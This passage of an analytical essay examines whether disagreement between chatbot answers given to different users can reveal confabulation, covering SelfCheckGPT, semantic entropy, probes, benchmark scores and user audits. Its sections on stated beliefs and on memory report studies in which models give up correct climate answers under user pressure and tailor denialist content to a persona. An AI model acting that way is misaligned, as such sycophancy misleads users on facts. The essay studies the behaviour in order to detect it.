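Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so a random detector would score 73 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve. The contradiction variant scored 92.5 and the chatbot variant 93.4, while GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5 at best. A variant that uses no language model, and judges each sentence by its rarest word across the samples, scored 85.6. On the harder task of finding entirely made-up sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, the chatbot variant scored only 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random detector.

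A handful of other users' conversations might provide most of the benefit of comparing many. When Manakul and colleagues used four versions instead of 20, the correlation between the chatbot variant's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. The correlation rose to 0.859 when they replaced those versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so it is better to check against a trustworthy source where one exists.

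The variants also treat omissions differently, which would matter a lot with real transcripts. If one user asks for a full biography and another for two lines, the long answer will contain many facts that the short one leaves out. The chatbot variant would tend to count those facts as unsupported. The contradiction variant is better suited to comparing transcripts because it measures only how much the texts conflict.

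### Reading the spread from a single answer

Sampling five to ten extra answers to each question takes five to ten times as much computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by estimating the spread in meaning from the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They sampled ten answers to each training question and labelled the question as high or low in semantic entropy. Then they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the hidden state at a single token. Because the labels come from the model's own answers, no one has to look up the correct answers.

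The probe works even on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. It transferred to new kinds of questions better than probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct, but Kossen and colleagues found that it did not perform as well as full sampling.

The company could run such a probe on every conversation. Outsiders can do something similar by feeding the finished text to a different model whose hidden states they can read. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to find statements that the documents supplied to a chatbot don't support, rather than to detect a spread of possible answers.

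### Scores in the 2026 benchmarks

Semantic entropy has done much worse in recent comparisons. The broadest, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with five sampled answers per question. The table gives AUROC for a selection of the detectors, averaged over the question-answering datasets.

| Detector | What it needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
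|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and their probabilities | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction variant | Sampled answers | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Model's stated confidence | One answer | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | One answer's probabilities | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
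| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on graded answers | Hidden states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity outperformed semantic entropy on all four models with far less computation. For someone who has only transcripts, SelfCheckGPT is the better of the two sampling methods, although on Qwen3 14B it did slightly worse than asking the model how confident it was.

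Oddly, the probe outperformed the entropy estimate it was trained to predict on three of the four models, whereas Kossen and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because an estimate from five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many questions averages out some of the noise.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to rate its own claims scored 0.688, and a simpler measure of agreement between five samples scored 0.638. Semantic entropy scored 0.527, and only after Cherif reversed its values because they were slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif's explanation is that these models converged on common misconceptions when wrong and gave more varied answers when right. An overseer without a set of checked answers would not have known to reverse the values.

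A third of Cherif's questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, and the models got 93% of these wrong. That is close to a worst case for any method based on disagreement. *OpenHalDet* also includes TruthfulQA, along with multiple-choice questions and questions with a source text.

The mix of questions probably explains a good part of the drop from 0.790. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured semantic entropy on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three of the question sets from the original experiments. It scored 0.73 to 0.78 on trivia and 0.66 to 0.72 on the other two sets. So the method still works moderately well on short factual questions, which are also where two users' answers are easiest to compare.

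Disagreement may be more useful when combined with other signals. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, but a detector that combined it with 30 other features, such as whether the answer survives a paraphrase of the question, scored 0.825. This fits the view in *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods, that consistency is "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

An overseer can't tell from these scores how much entropy should trigger an alarm. Cherif chose the best threshold for each detector on one set of questions and applied it to another. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA scored an average of 0.06 across the six detectors when applied to school science questions, where only 2.5% of the answers were wrong. A score of 1 would mean that a detector flagged every wrong answer and nothing else. A chatbot's users ask about many topics, so a single threshold for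 all of them would produce mostly false alarms on the topics where the model is reliable.

### Grouping errors

Everything so far depends on sorting the answers correctly. This failed when Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and reported a confabulation. The same rule would separate "Queens" from "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace.

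For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule is better for finding contradictions, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" can both be true. But it can also miss contradictions, because the original algorithm saves time by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group. That is safe if matching answers have the same meaning, but under the looser rule "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" came first, the algorithm could put all three in one group.

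Grouping errors also accumulate as the pool grows. Suppose the program wrongly separates 2% of the pairs that mean the same thing, independently each time, and compares every new answer with the first one. If twenty users all receive the same answer in different words, the program will report at least one false conflict 32% of the time. With a hundred users, this rises to 86%. An error rate that hardly matters for ten samples could produce too many false conflicts in a search through thousands of conversations. Overseers could avoid this by ignoring very small groups, but they would then miss the rare errors, which appear in those groups.

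### Long answers with many claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and two biographies of the same person may agree on most of them. It doesn't help much to regenerate each sentence and compare, because one version may turn to the person's family where another turns to their career. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by converting each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
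2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, given the text before the claim.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

The method was tested on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The method detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. The main source of error was step 2, because some of the questions did not target the claim well.

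Users' transcripts would not contain answers to such tailor-made questions. An overseer could still split the chatbot's long answers into claims and look for pairs about the same thing. But one biography might mention a person's birth year and another their birthplace, leaving nothing to compare. The number of users who asked about a person can therefore be much larger than the number of usable comparisons for any one fact.

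### Other languages

The tools for grouping answers work best in English, as do the models. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text, often by several times as much as the detectors' accuracy. A detector based on the models' internal states did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, but it transferred poorly to other languages when it was trained only on English examples.

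This result is better than one might expect, but a detector that works equally well in Bengali still misses more errors there because chatbots make more errors in Bengali. *OpenHalDet* suggests that results also depend heavily on the model. On its multilingual reading test, semantic entropy scored 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.52 for Qwen3 8B, which is hardly better than chance.

To group answers in five languages, Datta and colleagues replaced the entailment test with a numerical measure of how similar two answers are. This measure is cruder, because sentences that differ only in a name or a year can score as very similar, but it can compare answers across languages, which could be valuable. When Datta and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, it correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor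 Beach in Bengali. Comparing answers given in different languages would have exposed these errors even if everyone who asked in Hindi had been told Albemarle.

### Models that vary too little

Training can make a model's answers more uniform without making them more accurate. Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions. For about 12% of its false answers on one question set, all ten outputs were identical. Entropy is zero in these cases, however well the grouping works.

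How much an error varies also depends on the model. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), two models got a question about Dickens wrong. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* on all three attempts, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. An overseer who had measured how well disagreement detects confabulation in one chatbot could not assume the same for another, or for the next version of the same one.

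Li, Dai and Li tried to restore the variation by training models to express one answer in many ways. In one version, they paired each training question with several correct answers with the same meaning but different wording. The models' answers then became more varied in wording across all questions, but more varied in meaning mainly where the models were wrong. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to 0.807 for Llama and from 0.732 to 0.805 for Qwen2.5.

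Ordinary training on the same task, without the varied answers, had already raised Qwen's score to 0.803, so the varied answers added almost nothing. For Llama, ordinary training made no real difference, and the gain came from the varied answers. A company could in principle use such training to make its chatbot's confabulations easier to catch, though individual users might not like getting less consistent answers.

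### The blindness test

Even when a model's answers vary, its uncertainty can disappear partway through a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that this happens once the model has written a false statement, because it then gives a high probability to further false claims that fit the first.

His argument compares the model's probability $p_M$ for each possible next token with the probability $p_O$ from a stronger model. The gap between them is $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$, and its average square splits into two parts:

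$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part is the square of the average gap. The second measures how unevenly the gap is spread over the possible tokens. The model's own entropy enters the equation only through the first part, so a detector that uses only the model's own distribution cannot measure the second directly. Chakrabarti found that after a false claim began, the model's token-level entropy halved within one token, while the gap and its spread took three to five tokens to halve.

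He then tested what this means for semantic entropy. He had four Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked the claims against the web. He compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that came directly after it.

| Model | Entropy on first false claim | Entropy on the false claims after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
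| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were also far more later claims (10,900) than earlier ones (2,858), so the signal is weaker for most of the false claims in these answers.

"Blindness" is too strong a word for a drop of about a third. The comparison also covers only false claims. Estimating how many of the later false claims a detector would miss requires measuring the entropy on true claims in the same position. If that entropy is even lower, the detector could still tell true claims from false ones.

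Comparing separate users' conversations may avoid part of this problem. When a detector resamples a claim but keeps the preceding text, every sample follows from the same false statement. Two users' conversations don't share that text. If they start with different false statements, as with the politician's two birth years, the later claims will usually differ, even though each looks certain within its own conversation. This advantage disappears if both conversations start with the same false statement, because the later claims will then tend to agree.

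## Causes of disagreement other than confabulation

Comparing separate conversations is useful because a false statement in one doesn't constrain what the chatbot says in another. But users also differ in their beliefs, location, language and when they ask, and any of these differences can change the answer. The argument's third premise is that confabulation is nevertheless the main cause of disagreement between users' conversations.

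### Chance and context

Two users can get different answers because of the random draw, or because the model received something different from each of them. Information theory separates the two. Let $A$ be the answer to a given question and let $C$ be the user's *context*, meaning everything else that affects the answer: the exact wording, earlier messages, stored memories, search results, and the version of the model that handles the request. Then

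$$H(A) = H(A \mid C) + I(A;C)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of all the users' pooled answers. $H(A \mid C)$ is the average entropy within a single context, which overseers can estimate by resampling (rerunning a user's conversation many times). The *mutual information*, $I(A;C)$, measures how much the answer depends on the context, and overseers can detect it only by comparing contexts.

Suppose half of the users tell a chatbot that they believe the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the other half say they believe it is no, and the chatbot always agrees. Rerunning any one conversation gives the same answer every time, so resampling shows no disagreement. Yet the pooled answers split evenly, giving an entropy of one bit (0.69 nats). The table compares this chatbot with one that ignores the user's belief and guesses, and with one in between.

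| Chatbot | Within a context, $H(A \mid C)$ | Between contexts, $I(A;C)$ | Total, $H(A)$ | Two random users conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Agrees with the user 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Always agrees with the user | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |

Pooling the answers alone can't distinguish the three chatbots, and resampling alone will flag the first but pass the third. Rerunning the question without a stated belief doesn't help, because that is yet another context, in which the third chatbot might be right every time.

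Researchers developed this way of splitting uncertainty for ambiguous questions. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) gives the example "Who is the president of this country?", which even a well-informed model can't answer until it knows the country. In this work, $C$ is an interpretation of the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that variation between interpretations counts as ambiguity, and variation within one interpretation counts as the model's lack of knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proves that the variation within interpretations is zero if each interpretation leads to a single fixed answer. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes that this holds even when the fixed answers differ, as with the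 chatbot that always agrees.

The mathematics also applies to users' contexts, but that interpretation of the two terms doesn't. A model that knows nothing about a treaty might give 1951 to everyone who asks in English and 1953 to everyone who asks in Hindi. All of the variation would then be between contexts, even though the question isn't ambiguous. So the split shows where a disagreement comes from, but someone still has to work out whether it reflects a fault.

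### Identical prompts with one right answer

The premise should hold best when the context is fixed and only one answer can be right. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unstable Intelligence* with 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis, asking whether it was true or false, and compared the answers with the published findings. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

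| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Correct answers overall | 76.5% | 80% |

ChatGPT was consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses, counting both those it got right every time and those it got wrong every time. Press coverage, such as SciTechDaily's, gave the figure as about 73%, which includes only the hypotheses it got right every time.

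If the published findings are correct, every mixed result contains at least one error. The model was presumably guessing in these cases, so they count as confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and here disagreement is a good sign of it. But most of the models' wrong answers involve no disagreement. Hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong all ten times account for about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with about 59% for GPT-3.5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, the share of mixed results fell by a third, while the share that was always wrong did not change. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern as models got larger.

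Many of the repeated errors seem to come from a tendency to agree with the prompt. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support. If a user had stated the opposite of one of these hypotheses, the model might well have called that true too. Two users who phrased the question in opposite ways would then have received contradictory answers, exposing an error that repeating the same prompt could not.

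Legal questions are a harder case, because it is often unclear whether they have only one right answer. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, in which each task ran 1,000 times under settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. On complex tasks, the models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge and 17–61% consistent when applying the law to new facts. All four scored below 26% when they had to find and cite relevant authorities.

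These figures treat two answers as consistent only if both the conclusion and the reasoning match, so the models look less stable than they would if only conclusions were compared. Some of the variation is legitimate. Suppose a chatbot writes a memo telling one lawyer that a non-compete clause is enforceable, and another telling a second lawyer that it is too broad. Both memos could be defensible, as they could if two human associates had written them. If one memo cites a case that doesn't exist, that is a confabulation, but the overseer would discover it by looking up the case, and the disagreement would add little evidence.

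### Questions with many good answers

People often ask chatbots what to buy, read or visit, and the answers vary enormously without any of them being wrong. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the market research company, describes how 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times and sent in the answers. The prompts covered subjects such as chef's knives, science fiction novels and hospitals for cancer care. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Fishkin says someone would have to ask Google's AI about 124 times to get the same list twice.

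The amount of variation depended on how many good answers there were. The volunteers collected the names of more than 200 science fiction novels. The lists of Volvo dealers in Los Angeles were much more alike, because the area has only eleven. Two of the eleven did not appear in any answer. This omission is the closest thing to an error in this part of the study, and comparing the lists would not have revealed it, however many volunteers took part.

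Together with the Washington State results, this fits the premise poorly. The business hypotheses produced many errors but little disagreement, while the shopping questions produced almost total disagreement and hardly any errors. A program that groups answers only when they entail each other would put almost every shopping list in its own group and report close to the maximum semantic entropy. A program that checks only for contradictions would flag few of the lists, because recommending one good knife doesn't contradict the claim that another is good.

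Fishkin's worry about the hospitals shows that the lists can mislead. Someone whose friend has just been diagnosed with cancer may take a partly random list for a considered ranking. Every hospital on it may be excellent, but the suggestion that these are *the best* has little support if the next user gets a different set. That is fairly close to a confident claim without basis, and disagreement between users does reveal it. Since there is no factual error to correct, the sensible response would be to present the list differently.

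The study can't show that personalisation drives AI answers, although Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* says it provides data to support that belief. The volunteers used their normal settings, so each answer reflects both the random draw and any information the product had about that person. The design doesn't separate these two influences, so the study measured only the total variation in answers, $H(A)$. SparkToro's partner, Gumshoe.ai, sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, but Fishkin began by expecting such tracking to prove pointless.

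### Differences in wording

The same team asked 142 people to write their own prompts about headphones for a family member who travels. Search Engine Journal reports that the prompts had an average similarity in meaning of only 0.081, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. Even so, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55–77% of the 994 answers, so wording had a limited effect on these recommendations. The answers still varied considerably. At those rates, if two users each asked once, a given brand would appear in only one of their answers 35–50% of the time.

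For factual questions, differences in wording mostly help overseers. If two phrasings mean the same thing and only one answer can be true, conflicting answers mean that at least one is false, whether or not it is a confabulation. Rewording exposes the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, and Farquhar and colleagues would call at least some of these confabulations.

The danger is treating two different questions as the same. A program that measures similarity would rate "Is it safe to fly with a cold?" and "Is it safe to fly a plane with a cold?" as nearly identical, but their right answers differ.

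### Stated beliefs and pressure

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. UNESCO and University College London tested it in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, describes how the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate science questions, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

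*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If one user accepted the first answer to each question and another kept objecting, they would therefore end up with conflicting answers to roughly a third of the questions.

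This disagreement shows a fault, but it is hard to call the fault confabulation because the model had given the correct answer a moment earlier. It is a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues' test, although NIST's broader definition would count it as confabulation. The difference matters in practice because giving more facts to a model that already has the right answer may not stop it from yielding.

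An overseer wouldn't need other users' conversations to find the reversals in the UNESCO test, because each transcript contains both the correct answer and the later retraction. Comparing conversations matters more when users state their belief in the first message. The model then gives only one answer, which fits what the user already thinks, so the user has no reason to complain. The worked example is such a case, and it is probably the best case for comparing users instead of resampling, but the comparison finds sycophancy rather than confabulation.

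### Memory and personal details

In a product with memory, the model may receive a user's beliefs from stored notes even if the user hasn't mentioned them in the current conversation. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the campaign group questioned chatbots as two personas, one with beliefs that might make a person receptive to climate disinformation. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok and ChatGPT responded inconsistently to the two, and that Grok gave climate denial content to the persona it took to be anti-science. ChatGPT attached a warning when it recommended climate sceptics, according to Radio Free (2025), while Meta AI made similar recommendations to both personas.

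Users' conversations can also disagree because the chatbot chooses which sources to trust based on its impression of each user. For example, it may recommend a well-known climate sceptic to someone who seems likely to enjoy him. This is a fault, but it isn't confabulation, because the chatbot hasn't invented anything.

Personal details should often change a chatbot's answer. If a user's stored notes mention a late pregnancy, the chatbot should advise her against ibuprofen, although it may tell most other adults that an occasional dose is fine. Both answers are right, but they will seem contradictory to an overseer who can't see the notes. Giving the overseer access to the notes would expose the most private part of the user's record.

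Banyas and colleagues' *ConsistencyAI* shows how to isolate the effect of personal details. Its control runs use the same fictional person throughout to estimate how much answers vary within one context. Any further variation in the main runs comes from who is asking.

### Language and place

The UNESCO report also compared five models' accuracy across languages, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). Global Issues reports that their average accuracy was 88.6% in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

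These averages limit how often an English speaker and a Swahili speaker would get one correct answer and one wrong answer to the same question. If the model got every question wrong in Swahili that it got wrong in English, plus some more, this would happen on about 10% of questions. If it never got the same question wrong in both languages, it would happen on about 33%. The true figure is between the two, and it doesn't count questions on which both users got different wrong answers.

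Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, described the effect as getting "totally different responses" to the same question. These averages suggest a smaller effect, since most answers were correct in every language listed. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, relays the report's explanation that a multilingual model does not necessarily reason in one language and translate the result, so its performance in each language depends on the quality and quantity of training data in that language.

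A factual answer that is right in English and wrong in Swahili always shows a fault, but whether the fault is confabulation again depends on the definition. When Datta and colleagues' Llama model named the wrong capital of Irion County in Hindi, it had no basis for that name, though it could give the right one in English. Resampling in English would never have revealed the error. I would count this as confabulation for an overseer's purposes, because the Hindi-speaking user got an invented place.

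The correct answer to a question can depend on the user's location. The right number to call in an emergency is 911 in the United States and 112 in France. If a chatbot uses each person's location correctly, its answers to American and French users will also differ on tax, voting, medicine names and speed limits, without any error. Location and language often go together, but a user who asks in French may live in Montreal, so the overseer can't tell from language alone which answers should match.

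### Versions, routing and search results

"ChatGPT" and "Grok" each refer to a series of models, and a pool of conversations collected over a year will contain several of them. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler observed that Grok's answers about climate had changed from those of earlier versions and now included familiar denialist arguments. Two users who asked about climate, one before the update and one after, would have received conflicting answers. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok attributed it to xAI's effort to make it politically neutral. That may be true, but Grok's accounts of its own suspension are a reason not to rely on its explanation.

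The Washington State results suggest that changes between model versions are usually small. Overall accuracy rose by only 3.5 percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, and a hypothesis's score in one year correlated strongly with its score in the next (0.77), so the two models mostly erred on the same hypotheses. When versions disagree on a fixed fact, one of them is wrong, but it may be the one the company has already retired.

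Two users can also reach different models on the same day. According to the blog minimaxir, models based on GPT-5 can decide for each request whether to reason before answering. That could matter a good deal for tasks like Kalai and colleagues' letter counting, which a model does far better when it reasons. The disagreement would then reveal a real error, and the company could trace it to the routing if it had recorded each request's route.

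Web search can also make a chatbot's answers change. Vikati and Ong, in *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, asked ChatGPT for the best no-fee travel credit card. It recommended a Bank of America card, then a Chase card a few hours later, and then a Bilt card. The Chase recommendation came from the model's training data instead of a web search, so the product had changed its method as well as its answer. This is one anecdote, about a question with several good answers. Search Engine Journal reports a broader finding by the marketing company Ahrefs that two of Google's AI search features cite different sources 87% of the time for the same query, though different sources can support the same answer.

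If a price or a vote count changed between two searches, both answers can correctly report what was known at the time. If one search returned an outdated page, the resulting answer is wrong, but the model had a basis for it. Neither case is confabulation, and both are among the easier false alarms to remove, because the company can limit the comparison to conversations from the same day or check which pages the product retrieved.

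### Telling the causes apart in a pool of conversations

None of these studies measured what share of the disagreement in ordinary chatbot use comes from confabulation. For chatbot questions as a whole, I think the third premise is probably false, because many have several good answers or answers that properly depend on the user. The premise is much more plausible for questions with a single correct answer that is stable and the same for everyone, such as the date of a treaty. On those questions, a contradiction always means that somebody got a false answer. But the cause may still be sycophancy or a language the model handles poorly, so a contradiction is a better sign of error than of confabulation in particular.

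An overseer could use the entropy split to narrow down the cause. Suppose that everyone who asks about the treaty in English gets 1951, while those who ask in Hindi get 1951 half the time and 1953 the other half. With equal numbers of users, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average entropy within a language is 0.5 bits, all of it from Hindi, and the other 0.31 bits come from the difference between the languages. The overseer learns that the model is guessing in Hindi but is consistent in English, which they couldn't tell from the pooled figure alone.

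This calculation is harder with real conversations because nearly every user's full context is unique and produces only one answer. A program that treated each of them as a separate context would find no variation within any context and would attribute all of the disagreement to context, even if the model were guessing at random. The overseer has to sort conversations into broader groups, for example by language, version and week. Disagreement caused by any difference that the groups leave out, such as a belief that some users stated, is then counted together with disagreement due to chance.

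Small groups also exaggerate the effect of context. If a model picks between two answers with equal probability whatever the context, the true variation within each group is 1 bit and context has no effect. But if each group contains only two users, their answers will match half the time, and the estimated variation within groups will average 0.5 bits. Half of the disagreement will then seem to come from context. With ten users in each group, this mistaken share falls to about 8%. Common questions may have ten users for every language and version, but most obscure questions, on which models confabulate most, do not.

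## User audits and the public record of Grok's replies

Somebody has to collect contradictions before overseers can sort them by language, version or week, and the argument's fourth premise is that somebody can. Users are the natural people to try, since together they see every answer a chatbot gives, and they have found faults in other software by comparing what it showed each of them.

### Audits that begin by accident

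*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. The researchers collected 15 cases and examined four closely. Such an audit usually begins when someone stumbles on a problem and tells others about it. If enough people take an interest, they propose explanations and test them, and sometimes the company fixes the fault.

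In one case, in September 2020, a user of Twitter (now X) posted a picture of a video call between himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only the user. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Other users ran similar tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the software might favour McConnell's red tie, but the preview still showed McConnell after the ties were swapped. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had missed the problem. It promised to rely less on the algorithm and give users more control.

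These tests worked because anyone could upload the same image and look at the preview. A chatbot's answers are harder to test this way. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular false answer 20% of the time, and one user has seen it. A friend who asks the same question once has an 80% chance of not seeing that answer, and a friend who asks five times still has a 33% chance of not seeing it. The friend may well conclude that the first user made the answer up.

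The attention an audit gets depends only loosely on its evidence. In January 2019, a user had noticed the same cropping software cutting off two women's heads while keeping two men's, but few people joined in and the finding had little effect. On the review site Yelp, small business owners suspected that the company hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum, the story spread widely, and almost 700 lawsuits followed, but these failed for lack of scientific evidence. On Booking.com, guests who chose the lowest mark for every aspect of a hotel found that the site still gave it 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could verify this, but the site gave guests no way to talk to each other, so they could mention the fault only in their hotel reviews, and it got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

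Chatbot users are in much the same position as Booking.com's guests. Someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot can report it to the company or post about it elsewhere, but normally cannot find the other people who asked the same question.

### Organised audits

Researchers can also organise a *user audit*. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows two sets of AI-generated images side by side, helps users write a report on anything harmful they notice, and lists the topics other people have covered. Forty-five students used it to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

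This supports the idea that comparing outputs exposes faults that are not apparent in a single one. However, the students compared answers to different prompts, not different answers to the same prompt, and they were looking for bias rather than factual errors.

The students' reports clustered heavily. Of the 205 tags they used for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, even though the tool highlighted neglected topics. Students who looked at more of the supplied examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but the reports were often close variations on the examples. Volunteers looking for factual errors would probably cluster too, with many asking a chatbot to count the letters in a word and hardly any asking for the capital of Irion County.

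Deng and colleagues then paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of checkers agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. This tests whether a report makes sense, which is an easier test to pass than whether it is correct. The whole research team also understood a few reports that most checkers did not, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same group as the reporter. A vote on factual contradictions would have a further weakness, since the checkers may believe the same popular misconceptions that the model learned.

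Finding faults takes a lot of work, and the students tried about five sets of prompts for every report. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 people AI assistants that suggested ways to test a shopping chatbot, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. The share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted the assistants' judgments and drafts with little change. This could be a problem if the assistant and the chatbot share the same false beliefs, as Churilov's results on invented software packages suggest they sometimes would. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings, which is difficult when an error varies.

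Companies and event organisers have invited the public to look for flaws too. Twitter offered prizes in 2021 for finding harmful bias in its cropping software, and OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic answers. At the hacking conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies and found ways around their safety rules. These schemes suit failures that one person can demonstrate. A contradiction between a chatbot's answers to two users is harder to submit because each user has only one of the answers.

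### Donated and shared conversations

When whole conversations are pooled, nobody has to notice a fault first. WildChat offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. ShareGPT, a browser extension, let users publish their ChatGPT conversations at a link, and Vicuna, an open model, was trained on about 70,000 of them.

People have used these collections mostly to train models and to study how others use chatbots. They are rather small for finding contradictions. Suppose one conversation in a million asks about a certain obscure treaty. WildChat's 1.04 million transcripts would then contain about one on average, with a 28% chance of containing the two or more needed for a comparison. A billion conversations would contain about a thousand. Donated transcripts can therefore reveal contradictions on popular questions, but seldom on obscure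 ones.

The donors also choose themselves, and may avoid sharing a conversation about their health or their employer, which could expose them.

### Selection, coordination and forgery

People share funny or shocking answers far more readily than dull ones. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are absurdly wrong and 10% are wrong in some boring way, such as a date that is off by two years. If users post one in a hundred of the absurd answers and one in ten thousand of the boring ones, the absurd answers will outnumber the boring ones on social media by ten to one, although they are ten times rarer. An overseer who relied on these posts would work on the wrong problem. The posts also leave out the thousands of users who got a correct answer, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

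Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so the cases have a similar limitation. They show that users can find serious faults, but not how many faults users overlook.

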